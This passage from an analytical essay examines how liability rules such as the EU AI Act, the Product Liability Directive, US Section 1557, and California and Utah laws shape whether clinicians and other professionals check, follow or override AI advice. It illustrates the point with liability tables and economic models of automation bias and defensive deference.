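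These figures assume that the judge faces no penalty for the algorithm's silence. If the algorithm is silent only in doubtful cases, critics could say that the silence should have warned the judge. They might also obtain the hidden score after a crime, and the court would then look worse than if the judge had seen it.

Withholding advice can help with automation bias as well, since a person without advice has to look at the evidence. The study of 259 clinicians that found harm from inaccurate AI predictions also tested selective prediction, in which the system withholds predictions that may be unreliable. This largely restored the clinicians' accuracy, but when the system withheld its prediction, they missed more diagnoses and more necessary treatments than when they worked without AI. These results are evidence about how advice affects judgment, not about fear of blame. It also has to be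 easy to notice that advice has been withheld. The students in Skitka's flight experiment missed events that the aid failed to report, and a radiologist could similarly mistake a withheld result for a negative one.

### Making the AI's output the standard of care

Some legal scholars and AI specialists propose that courts should treat the AI's output as the standard of care, the level of care that the law expects of a doctor. Dai and Singh, in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, compare this proposal with current American practice in a model of a doctor choosing between a standard and a nonstandard treatment. When a patient comes to harm, the doctor is liable in these cases:

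| AI recommends | Doctor gives | Liable under current practice? | Liable if the AI sets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | No | No |
| Standard | Nonstandard | Yes | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Standard | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | Yes | No |

Under current practice, a doctor who doubts the AI has a legal reason to defer when it recommends the standard treatment, but overriding it is legally safer when it recommends a nonstandard one. If the AI's recommendation were the legal standard of care, following it would be the only legally safe choice, whatever treatment it recommended. A doctor who had already seen the recommendation would then have a very strong incentive to defer defensively.

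Dai and Singh study the earlier choice of whether to consult the AI at all. They find that liability can lead doctors to use AI where it adds little and avoid it where it could help. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a doctor is 95% sure that each of 1,000 patients needs a nonstandard dose, and the AI is right 80% of the time. If she gives them all that dose, she will harm 50 of them, and the AI will have advised against it for 40 of those 50. If she is only 85% sure, she will harm 150, and the AI will have advised against the dose for 120 of them. Each of those warnings is evidence for a lawsuit. Consulting the AI and ignoring it is therefore fairly safe when she is nearly certain, and she may do so because insurers pay her for using it. Consulting it is riskier when she is less certain, which is when its advice would be most useful.

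A more accurate AI can make this worse. If it were right 90% of the time, it would have advised against the dose for 45 of the 50 patients she harmed when she was 95% sure, so she would have more reason not to consult it. Other doctors give the standard treatment without consulting the AI, so that it can't recommend the alternative.

These problems remain if the AI's output becomes the standard. In the model, this change improves doctors' use of AI for some patients and worsens it for others, so neither rule is always better. Dai and Singh also consider an insurer that pays for AI only when the doctor follows its advice. This reduces unnecessary use, but it penalizes the doctor financially for every override, including correct ones.

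### What current rules do about overriding

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which it calls automation bias, and can disregard or override that output. Another article requires organisations to give those people the necessary training, authority and support. Neither article protects them from blame if an override goes wrong. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

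The EU also revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to cover software (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025, *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*). The revised directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and makes it easier for injured people to claim against a manufacturer, but it does not decide when a doctor is negligent. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in February 2025. Natale argues that the ordinary rules of professional negligence should still apply when a doctor controls the AI, and that a doctor who refuses without good reason to use a suitable system might also be negligent. Liability for refusing would put more pressure on doctors to use AI, though not necessarily to follow its advice.

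In the United States, a federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health providers from using decision tools in ways that discriminate. *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models the rule as a penalty for following a wrong recommendation from a tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group, which discourages deference. In the model, though, doctors respond to a modest penalty by consulting the AI less for those patients, who then lose its benefits. A larger penalty can reverse this by leading the developer to improve the tool for those patients.

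California and Utah have focused on the clinician's own judgment. AB 1979, which Newsom signed, requires health facilities to take "reasonable steps" to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when AI informs their care, according to Nonalgorithmic. The law might lead some hospitals to stop penalising overrides, but the explicit protection was in the vetoed bill. In November 2026, Utah officials published a draft law that defines meaningful review of a clinical AI's output. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that a licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient, and that the draft would not protect against malpractice claims.

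| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the penalty for overriding |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed for high-risk systems | None; it only ensures that people can override |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to new products from December 9 | None directly |
| US Section 1557 rule | In force | None; it penalises some reliance |
| California AB 1979 | Signed | Possibly indirect |
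| California AB 2575 | Vetoed | Would have barred retaliation by employers |
| Utah draft | Not yet introduced | None; it targets careless approval |

### Who should pay when the AI is wrong?

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the association wants manufacturers to pay instead, along with hospitals that require doctors to use a particular system. The association points out that a doctor may be unable to check what information went into a recommendation. Developers can currently try to avoid liability by leaving the decision to the doctor. In an Alabama case, the developer of a heart-screening tool was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions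 to doctors.

Moving liability to developers could increase defensive deference if the protection covers only doctors who followed the AI. Consider again the worker whose system is wrong 18% of the time, for whom a check costs one point and a wrong decision ten. In some cases that she can't check further, she is 60% sure that the advice is wrong. The table shows what she does if someone else bears part of her losses:

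| Who bears the losses | Value of a check | Cost of following in the uncertain case | Cost of overriding | Her behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker bears them all | 1.8 | 6 | 4 | Checks; overrides |
| The developer bears half if she followed the AI | 0.9 | 3 | 4 | Does not check; follows |
| Her employer bears half of every loss | 0.9 | 3 | 2 | Does not check; overrides |
| Her employer bears every loss from an override | 0 | 6 | 0 | Does not check; overrides everything |

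Protecting the doctor only when she follows the AI's advice makes both problems worse, because she stops checking the advice and also follows it when she thinks it is wrong. Sharing every loss equally leaves her with no reason to defer defensively, but she still stops checking. Fully protecting her when she overrides the AI makes her reject even advice she is almost sure is right. A real doctor also cares about her patients and would not go that far, but the incentive would push her in that direction.

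Obidzinski and Oytana reach a similar conclusion about checking. In their model, an AI recommends a risky action, such as an aggressive treatment, and the user decides how much effort to put into finding out whether it is worthwhile in this case. The benefit she sees in more effort is

*α*(1 − *q*)(1 − *v*)*c*,

where *α* is her share of the liability, *q* is how accurate she believes the AI to be, *v* is the chance that the action is worthwhile if the AI is right, and *c* is the harm if the AI is wrong. If she thinks the AI is wrong 5% of the time when the true figure is 10%, she sees only half of the benefit. If the law also halves her share of the liability, she sees only a quarter. Relieving her of liability therefore has the same direct effect on her effort as more automation bias.

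In this model, it is best for users to bear all the liability if they judge the AI's accuracy correctly. If they overestimate it, sharing liability with the manufacturer can be better, because the manufacturer would otherwise profit from their mistake. For example, users who overvalue improvements in accuracy will pay so much for them that the manufacturer spends more on accuracy than it is worth. Making the manufacturer share the liability can correct this, and users may then check the less accurate system more carefully. But bearing less liability also directly reduces users' effort, so they check more overall only if the first effect is larger.

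The model doesn't account for defensive deference because it fixes in advance how the user responds to each recommendation, so she can't choose to follow advice she doubts in order to protect herself. Its case for full user liability therefore holds only if the user bears the same loss for a mistake whether she followed the AI or overrode it. A hospital that prefers to share its staff's losses equally would need to give them another reason to check. Random reviews could do this if careless agreement had the same consequences as a careless override.
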